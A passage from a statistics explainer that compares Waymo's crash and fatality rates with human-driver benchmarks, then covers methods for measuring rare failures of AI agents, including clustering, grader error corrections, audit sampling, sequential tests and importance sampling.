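Adding up the expected crashes weights the human rates by Waymo's miles in each area and gives a reduction of 67%, compared with 68% in the pooled comparison. The pooled figure could have been misleading because Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, while human drivers are spread differently over the four areas.

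The 68% reduction is lower than the company's 82% mainly because it covers police-reportable crashes of every severity, including many that injured nobody. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study by Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used a similar measure and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. When Teoh and colleagues looked only at crashes with injuries, they found 81% fewer, almost the same as the company's figure.

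The researchers and Waymo both found an injury crash rate just over 80% lower for Waymo than for human drivers, but their underlying numbers were quite different. The researchers' rates were 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while the company's were 0.67 and 3.77. The researchers excluded minor cases from Waymo's count, whereas the company counts every alleged injury and raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. The agreement is good evidence that neither way of handling unreported crashes produced the result.

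The two benchmarks disagree about San Francisco, however. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its injury benchmark is 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, close to the 1.33 and 1.73 of Teoh and colleagues. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is 4.56 and theirs is 1.27. This is likely because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars at that time drove roughly within San Francisco itself, and the company weights its benchmark towards the streets they use. If those streets are much more dangerous than the surrounding region, the institute's 35% understates Waymo's advantage in the city. But the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there depends heavily on its local benchmark being right.

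### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test with no deaths would need to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million, so its record has only now become long enough for an absence of deaths to be meaningful evidence. At the national death rate they used, about three deaths would be expected over that distance.

Driverless Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area called one in San Francisco in January 2025 the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The company's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then struck the motorcyclist, and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe,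 Arizona* (2025).

So there were at least two fatal crashes in the period. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most one more could have been fatal, unless the company is still waiting for a police report. CBS News reported another death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period ended, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Two deaths where three were expected are not evidence of a difference, since drivers with the national rate would have two or fewer 43% of the time. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's first four areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo drove.

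Two fatal crashes against an expected six give a rate ratio of 0.33, with an exact interval of about 0.04 to 1.2. Human drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time over the same distance. If there was a third fatal crash, the corresponding probability is 15%. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers but does not establish it. If the ratio stayed at one third, the interval would exclude 1 after about 400 million miles.

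Both deaths occurred when other drivers ran into Waymos. Excluding them would be fair only if the human figure also excluded crashes in which another driver ran into the human-driven vehicle. If those were half of the six, human drivers would have caused three fatal crashes and Waymo none. Equally safe driving would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the conclusion would be much the same.

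Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because its vehicles have driven too few miles. It points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But rerunning crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, written for Bloomberg, Zipper (2026) answered that we don't know. That answer is still right for deaths, but it is hard to defend for injuries on Waymo's streets.

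### Which drivers, roads and weather

The average human driver is an easy standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than this is not enough to call a car "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change current conditions on the roads. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover. Sober, attentive drivers would have to crash 82% less often than the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate.

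Some narrower benchmarks exist. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% against recent models, which have better safety equipment, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a benchmark of human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco, who do the same job as a robotaxi, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot service there at the time.

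Differences in where and when the vehicles drive could bias the comparison either way. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads probably make serious injuries less likely. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night. Without mileage by speed limit and hour, nobody can say how far these effects cancel out.

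The results also apply only to places like those where the cars have driven. Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Its cities get hardly any snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where the company has since had to suspend its service.

### Fault and empty cars

Waymo counts every crash, whoever caused it, and treats fault as a legal question. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* used crash reports to examine who ran into whom in 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo.

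A car that stops unexpectedly can help cause another driver to run into it. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that the rate in two-vehicle crashes was instead 40% lower, although the interval for the ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes no difference. The reduction was much larger, at 91%, for crashes in which the Waymo hit the car in front.

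Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result without mileage data, which allowed the analysis to include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so for human drivers as a group the two counts are equal. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck (interval 0.05 to 0.23). The method uses the number of times a car is struck as a measure of how much it drives in traffic. Abrupt braking would inflate that number and make the ratio misleadingly low.

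Waymo's comparison leaves out some crashes that a Waymo may have helped to cause. It covers only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. In October 2025, a Waymo not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a lane. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway.

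Many Waymos also have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of serious crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of serious crashes of driverless cars, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With only occupied driverless cars included, the gap was 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

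That figure is for injuries per crash, not per mile, so it does not mean 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is spurious. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. If a crash injures fewer people because the car has no driver, the public still benefits, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the gain.

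### Company data

Waymo employees have written much of the research on its safety. They publish in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the mileage and the list of crashes behind its figures, so others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is more valuable than a repetition because it uses a different definition and benchmark.

But both analyses depend on Waymo for the miles and the crash reports. NHTSA can investigate a company that reports inconsistently, and a serious crash would be hard to hide, but the company chooses how to word its reports. Jang found signs that the wording matters. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but a language model that classified crashes from the companies' written descriptions recognised this in only 7. In 46% of the crashes for which the structured data named a police agency,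 the description never mentioned the police and the model classed the crash as not police-reportable.

Teoh and colleagues relied on the same descriptions to decide which crashes to count. They recommend that NHTSA record damage and crash type in standard categories and require every company to report its mileage by month and place. They also consider their method unsustainable, because three people can't keep reading every report as the fleets grow.

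### Many comparisons and changing software

Testing many crash types at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If Waymo's cars were exactly as safe as human drivers in all eleven crash types, and each test independently had a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result must have less than a 0.45% chance of arising by luck.

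The main results pass easily, because luck can't explain 15 intersection crashes against an expected 404. Some smaller results don't, such as the reduction in miscellaneous airbag crashes (two against an expected nine). Waymo marks it as statistically significant, but luck alone would produce a difference that large roughly 1% of the time, which is too often to pass.

Pooling all the miles is also a problem because the cars' software changed many times. Waymo replies that dividing the record by software version would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic braking. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether each new version is ready, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

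The record shows no sign that Waymo's crash rate has risen much. In the IIHS study, the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 13 airbag crashes in 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of 2024, or 0.30 per million miles. The airbag crash rate for the whole record is now 0.29.

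However, a recent change would barely affect an average over so many miles. If the latest software had doubled the rate of airbag crashes over the last 20 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.29 to 0.31. To detect such a change, an analyst has to look at the recent miles separately. Over those 20 million miles, human drivers would have about 32 airbag crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about six at their usual rate.

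Comparing periods is also difficult because the definitions change. Waymo's published injury rate was 0.41 per million miles in the study of 7.1 million miles and is 0.67 now, but the increase doesn't by itself show that the cars have become less safe. In March 2025 the company began to include injuries of unknown severity, and it has since added new cities. NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025, and Waymo had to revise how it processes the federal data. To find out whether the cars have become safer, an analyst must recount the old crashes under the new definitions.

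## Repeated runs, related cases and mislabelled failures

A million recorded runs can hold far less information than a million independent trials. The intervals in the Waymo comparison assume that crashes are independent and correctly labelled. Testers of language-model agents often run the same task many times and have a program or another model label the results, so they can't safely make either assumption.

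### Clustering and the design effect

Results are clustered when trials in the same group tend to succeed or fail together. A group might be all the runs of one task, the replies in one conversation or the trips down one flooded street. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a group are. It is 0 if two trials from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and 1 if every trial in a group has the same result.

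With m trials in each group, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall failure rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 in the design effect is the variance each trial contributes by itself, and the rest comes from the m − 1 other trials, which tend to err in the same direction. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate.

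Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tasks from real use and runs an agent 1,000 times on each. One task in 100 contains a trap that makes the agent fail 1% of the time, and the agent never fails on the others. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so the tester expects 100 failures in the million runs. The intraclass correlation is only about 0.01, but the design effect is about 11, so the million runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 92,000 independent runs would.

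With independent trials, the count would typically be within about 10 of the expected 100. Here the typical error is 33, because the number of tasks with a trap varies by about three from sample to sample and each of those tasks adds about ten failures. Repeating the same 1,000 tasks more often would hardly help, because the effective sample size would stay close to 100,000 however many runs the tester added.

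Clustering can also make equally good agents appear different. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good agents working on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

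### Variation between tasks and between runs

A hierarchical model separates the two sources of chance in such a test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe one with two stages. The tester first draws task i, on which the agent has some fixed chance θᵢ of success. The tester then runs the agent m times on that task, and each run succeeds independently with probability θᵢ. For M tasks, the variance of the average success rate is:

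V/M + Q/(M·m)

V is the variance of θᵢ between tasks, and Q is the average of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), which measures how much runs of the same task differ. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. Substituting the intraclass correlation, V/(V + Q), into the design effect gives the same variance.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, choosing each task's chance of success at random between 0 and 1. The agent succeeded in 48% of the 400 runs. If all the runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval would have been about 43% to 53%. The hierarchical model gives a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval of about 34% to 63%. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would have left a standard error of about 7.1 points.

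When every task has the same number of runs, the tester calculates the success rate on each task, takes the standard deviation of those M rates and divides it by √M. To estimate V alone, the tester takes the variance of those rates and subtracts the part expected from chance differences between runs.

A tester who wants the overall rate should therefore usually run new tasks rather than repeat old ones. In this simulation, using the same number of runs to try 400 different tasks once each would have given a standard error of 2.5 points. Repeats are useful when setting up a task is expensive, or when the tester cares only about those 20 tasks and not the wider population they came from. The model also assumes that the tester drew the tasks at random, and repeats cannot correct an unrepresentative choice.

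### Success on one try and on every try

Repeated runs do reveal whether an agent is consistent. Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A stricter measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability θ:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)^k

pass^k = θ^k

If θ is 90% and k is 4, pass@k is 99.99% and pass^k is 66%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one. When an agent issues refunds unsupervised, pass^k matters more.

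The average success rate doesn't determine either measure. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the average chance of succeeding at a task four times in a row is 66% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The tester therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

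*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) is a benchmark built around consistency. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants. All five scored 100% on the corresponding measure that allows retries, so they could solve the problems but did not always do so.

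The 86% does not measure reliability in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam contains more awkward questions than a natural sample would. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a user who never uploads pictures might see far fewer of them.

Comparing success rates with one try and with several can show what an update changed. Milletarì and Kundu tested a version of the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on 507 business tasks. Its single-try success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five areas of business. But with five tries allowed, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. Its measured success rate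 fell on 126 tasks, although many of the changes on individual tasks were small enough to be due to chance.

Repeated tests can agree on the best response even when that response rarely succeeds. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways an agent can respond to a failure partway through a task (retrying, checking the work and handing over to another agent) and examined whether repeated tests gave the same best response. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the tests agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen response succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. In every case of agreement, all three responses had failed and so tied for best. Xu and colleagues also prove that two responses with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%, so a tester who records only the winner can't tell a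 good agent from a bad one.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can produce a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of a million runs, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of successes. It will report 90 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. The grader has labelled 99.9% of the runs correctly, but only about 8% of the failures it reports are real, and the reported failure rate is almost eleven times the true one.

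A grader that caught every failure would make the total slightly worse, raising it to about 1,100. Cutting false alarms tenfold would lower it to 190. Missed failures can lower the reported rate by at most the share the grader misses, but as failures become rarer, false alarms can raise the reported rate to any multiple of the true one.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem every day when it uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to prohibited content. If that share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable views, about half of its flags are mistakes. The team therefore writes the model's instructions to minimise false alarms while still catching enough violations. When the measured rate jumps, they suspect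 the model first, so they label the same sample again and have experts review the cases that affect the estimate most.

### The standard correction

If the tester knows how often the grader errs, simple algebra can recover the true rate. Let r be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of successes that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported rate = r·μ + f·(1 − μ)

Solving for μ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

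μ = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 100 failures per million, the true rate.

In practice, the tester has to estimate r and f from runs with reliable labels, which people usually provide. When failures are rare, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f has a large effect. If the tester estimated f as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be about 211 per million. An estimate of 0.11% would give about −11 per million, which is impossible. To reduce the typical error in the corrected rate to 10 per million, the tester would need reliable labels for about 12 million successful runs, far more than the test contains.

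This happened with a real grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used the correction in a study of recommendation systems that suggest items missing from the catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also fails as r approaches f, because the denominator approaches zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires r and f to differ. If they were equal, the grader would flag successes at the same rate as failures, and its labels would contain no information about the failure rate.

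*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions over several messages, and found that the grader checking them caught only about 18% to 22% of failures. On one set of conversations, it flagged none. The agent may have made no mistakes, or it may have made a kind that the grader can't detect. The paper argues that no correction can recover the true failure rate from such a result without independent human labels.

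Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when f is more than about a tenth of the reported rate, or when the grader's disagreement with people is large enough to look like a real trend. Otherwise they publish the uncorrected figure. They estimate r and f from a random part of the same sample, because a hand-picked set of clear examples would overstate the grader's accuracy. Testers need the correction most when f is close to the reported rate, but that is also when it is least stable.

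### Correcting a cheap method with a small audit

Prediction-powered inference uses reliable labels in a different way. The tester applies a cheap method, such as an automatic grader or a simulator, to every case and a reliable method to a random few. The estimate has two parts:

estimated μ = average cheap result + average of (reliable result − cheap result) in the audited cases

The second part removes the cheap method's average error without assuming anything about the cause. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the full method in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing number of uses in AI testing.

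Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They drew a large set of tasks and starting positions, ran all of them in a simulator and repeated a random few on a real robot. Each real attempt had a matching simulated one, with the same objects in the same places.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated attempts. The tester runs 50 other set-ups both in the simulator and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 41 of the simulated runs but only 35 of the real ones. The simulated success rate for these set-ups is 12 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from 80% gives a corrected success rate of 68%.

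The gain in precision depends on how well the simulated and real results match case by case. If the simulator was wrong in only six of the 50 set-ups, the typical error of the corrected rate is 4.8 points. With the 50 real attempts alone, the typical error would be 6.5 points, and the tester would need about 92 real attempts to reduce it to 4.8. But if the simulated and real results were unrelated, the correction would add enough uncertainty to raise the typical error to 8.6 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

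Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real attempts in their experiments. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too unrealistic to help. Their intervals remain valid for small samples even when the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes them wide.

This method also works less well when failures are rare. In the example with 100 failures in a million runs, the grader mislabels about 1,010 runs, roughly ten times the number of failures. If people audited 10,000 runs at random, the corrected failure rate would have a typical error of about 320 per million. With the same 10,000 human labels and no grader, the error would be about 100 per million. A later version of the method can give the grader's labels less weight, which avoids this loss of accuracy, but here it would improve very little on the human labels alone.

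The tester can do much better by choosing which runs to audit based on the grader's reports. Suppose people check all 1,090 flagged runs and a random 10,000 of the rest. They find the 90 real failures among the flagged runs. Each failure they find among the others counts about 100 times, because they checked only one in 100 of those runs. This needs about 11,000 labels and gives a typical error of about 32 per million.

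Most such audits would find none of the ten missed failures and give a rate of 90 per million. By the rule of three, the unflagged runs could still contain up to about 300 failures. Auditing the flagged runs therefore sets a firm lower limit with few labels, but a firm upper limit requires many more.

### Graders that treat agents differently

When testers compare several agents, they often measure the grader's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's score. Ameur and colleagues argue that these corrections can be badly wrong even if the grader isn't told which agent it is grading, because it reads a record of each agent's actions and some records are harder to judge than others. They cite an analysis in which three AI graders recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs when the record was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long.

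In an invented example, the grader recognises 90% of successes in short records and 50% in long ones, and it wrongly passes 10% of failures. Agent A always works briefly and agent B at length:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
| Rate the grader reports | 50% | 34% |
| Rate after a shared correction | 67% | 40% |

The shared correction assumes that the grader recognises 70% of successes, the average of the two figures. It raises both scores but leaves the worse agent well ahead.

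Ameur and colleagues measured the effect in a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. With the shared correction, the estimate of one agent's success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average, and the agents were never ranked correctly in 250 repetitions. The correction's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time.

Ameur and colleagues then audited a random sample of each agent's runs, giving each sampled run a correct label, and used a method related to prediction-powered inference. The method divides each audited correction by the probability of auditing that run. Each agent's average error fell below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. The method works even if the grader's errors follow no known pattern, as long as the audit is random, its probabilities are known and the human labels are right. They have not yet tried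 the whole procedure on real agents with live graders.

### Faulty automatic checkers

A fixed program used as a grader can contain a bug, even though it seems safer than a language model because it applies the same rule every time. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found a bug in a test based on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by changing a database. The checker compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one a correct solution would produce.

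To make the comparison, the checker reset the database, carried out the correct solution in it and did not restore the agent's version. The benchmark's own software reads the verdict before this can cause an error. Chen's software scored each run again afterwards, so it compared the correct solution with itself, and an agent that did nothing except say goodbye could pass.

Chen corrected the scores by replaying every recorded action on a clean database. Over 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The faulty scoring had missed 1,244 of the 1,491 failures. It had inflated each agent's success rate by between 24 and 34 percentage points, some more than others. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third and Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first, although its lead over the next agent could be due to chance.

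More runs would only have made the wrong figure look more precise. Chen recommends testing the checker on cases with known answers before using it. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and checking the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged. Chen inserted 21 faults into three versions of the checker to see whether such tests would find them. The tests caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and version that demonstrably changed the checker's behaviour.

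### Checking the results as they arrive

Even with correct labels and independent tasks, a tester can get a misleading result by choosing when to stop. Each extra look at the results is another chance to be misled, and a tester who stops when the result looks good will tend to stop when luck has improved it. Ameur and colleagues simulated tests of 3,000 runs each and checked an ordinary 95% interval after every run. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the tests.

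Sequential analysis allows for repeated checking. One approach treats the test as a series of fair bets against the claim that the tester wants to disprove. Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and expects it to fail about once in 10,000. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each run:

- After a success, multiply the stake by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
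- After a failure, multiply it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the hoped-for rate divided by its probability at the limit. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the stake stays the same on average, and if it fails more often, the stake tends to shrink. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

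With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after 3,327 runs. The fixed test described earlier needs about 3,000, so being able to check the results at any time requires about 11% more runs. A failure divides the stake by ten, and the tester needs another 2,557 successes to make up for it. With one failure, the test takes about 5,900 runs, compared with 4,740 for a fixed test planned from the start to allow one failure. However, the tester can continue after an unexpected failure without making the test invalid, which isn't possible with a fixed test.

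A confidence sequence extends this idea to an interval. The tester bets against every possible failure rate at once and keeps the rates for which the stake has not reached 20. This gives an interval after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. In the simulations by Ameur and colleagues, 99.5% of the confidence sequences contained the true rate in every interval. At the end of the test, the intervals were wider on average than ordinary ones.

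The guarantee requires the failure rate to stay constant, so the tester has to start a new sequence after each update. The guarantee also doesn't hold if many runs come from the same few tasks.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Running a full agent benchmark is expensive, so developers may want to run only part of it. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results to study how much of a benchmark is needed to decide which of two agents is better. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the results in random order and checked when the partial results supported the same decision as the full benchmark. A share of the tasks counted as enough if wrong decisions were rare, the sample included every group of tasks in about the right proportion, and at most a quarter of the comparisons remained undecided.

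| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% |

After a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the method rarely chose the wrong agent, but it left 94% of the comparisons undecided. Larger differences are easier to settle. On SWE-bench Lite, 35% of the tasks were enough to determine whether one agent led by more than 10 percentage points.

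Huang also tried running the cheapest tasks first. On τ-bench, running a quarter of the tasks this way cost only 11.5% as much as running the full benchmark, but the sample never included every type of task in the right proportion. This method also wrongly rejected both agents that led by more than 10 points on the full benchmark.

These shares show only how soon a partial run matches the full one, and the full benchmark is itself a small sample of the tasks an agent might face. Suppose two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, and one leads by 2 percentage points. With 300 independent tasks, the standard error of the lead is about 2.6 points, so the order could easily reverse on another 300. The tester would need about 1,900 tasks for a 2-point lead to be just statistically significant. If the agents had faced separate sets of tasks, and each succeeded about half the time, each set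 would need about 4,800.

Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to identify the best way for an agent to recover from a failure. They used a cautious test that makes no assumption about the success rates. With 128 runs of each option, they confirmed a 40-percentage-point lead 97.9% of the time, but even with 512 runs of each, they confirmed a 6-point lead less than 0.1% of the time.

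## Sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting the estimate

Importance sampling produces dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and gives each resulting failure less weight to correct for this. Statisticians used it to study rare events in insurance, finance and queueing before engineers applied it to driverless cars. It can reduce the number of trials needed by a factor of thousands when the tester knows where the agent is likely to fail. If the tester has overlooked a kind of failure, the estimate is usually too low, and its confidence interval does not reveal the error.

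### How the weights work

The tester replaces the natural distribution p with another distribution, q, that makes dangerous scenarios more common. After drawing n scenarios from q and running the agent in each, the tester gives every failure a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimated μ = (sum of the weights of the failures) / n

If q makes a scenario 100 times as common as it is in real use, a failure in that scenario counts as one hundredth of a failure.

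To see why the estimate is still unbiased, consider what a single scenario adds to it on average. A trial draws scenario x with probability q(x), the agent then fails with probability P(F | x), and the failure adds p(x)/q(x):

q(x) · P(F | x) · p(x)/q(x) = P(F | x) · p(x)

The q(x) cancels and leaves the term for x in the formula for μ. Adding these terms over all scenarios therefore gives μ, whatever q the tester chose.

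The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero, so if the agent can fail in a scenario that q never produces, that scenario's term is missing and the estimate is too low on average. The tester also has to know p(x) to calculate the weight, so errors in the model of natural traffic carry over into the estimate. If drivers in the model cut in 50% more often than real drivers, failures caused by cutting in will count 50% too much, however many tests the tester runs.

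### A worked example

Suppose a self-driving car encounters a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van on one trip in 10,000. The car hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases and never fails otherwise, so its failure rate is one in a million trips. Measuring that rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 failures, or 96 million natural trips.

The tester now gives half of all trials to this situation and the other half to ordinary trips. The weight of a failure with a pedestrian is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Half a percent of the trials end in a failure, so 96 failures take only 19,200 trials:

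96 × 0.0002 / 19,200 = 0.000001

This is the correct rate, and it took 1/5,000 as many trials. The precision is the same because there are still 96 failures, all with equal weight.

### A failure that nobody suspected

Suppose the car also fails on one ordinary trip in a million because low sun hides a traffic light, and nobody has thought of this. The true failure rate is now two in a million. The test includes 9,600 ordinary trips, so there is about a 99% chance that it will contain no low-sun failures. The tester will then report about one failure per million trips, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The estimate is half the true rate, and the whole interval is well below it.

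The estimate is still unbiased because it is far too high in the other 1% of tests, which balances the common underestimates on average. A low-sun failure has a weight of about 2, 10,000 times the weight of a pedestrian failure, so a single one raises the estimate to about 105 per million, more than 50 times the true rate. A tester who runs the test only once doesn't benefit from this averaging and will probably get an underestimate.

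By the rule of three, 9,600 ordinary trips without an unsuspected failure limit the rate of such failures to about 310 per million. The tester has measured the rate of pedestrian failures to within 20% but can't rule out that other failures are 300 times as common. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one low-sun failure, the tester would need about 6 million trials, twice as many as with natural sampling.

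### Learning from weaker agents

In 2018 two research groups used programs to find dangerous situations instead of relying on an engineer to name them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested two kinds of simulated agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

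After training, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, and its training had taken only 300,000 attempts. These falls were too rare for a neural network to learn what caused them. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the network on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell much more often. They assumed that the trained agent would fail in similar ways.

The network predicts the probability f(x) that the agent will fail from each starting position x. To choose a test, the program draws a position from the natural distribution and accepts it with probability √f(x). If it rejects the position, it draws another. Rejecting a position takes little compute because the program runs the agent only from accepted positions. Each failure then gets a weight proportional to 1/√f(x).

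Uesato and colleagues prove that sampling positions in proportion to how common they are, multiplied by the square root of their predicted failure probability, gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. For example, if two positions are equally common and the agent fails 100 times as often from the first, the first should get ten times as many tests. Giving it 100 times as many would leave too few tests for the second position, and each failure there would have a very large weight in the estimate.

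The predictor helped much more with finding a failure than with measuring the failure rate:

| Task | Attempts with natural sampling | Attempts with the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
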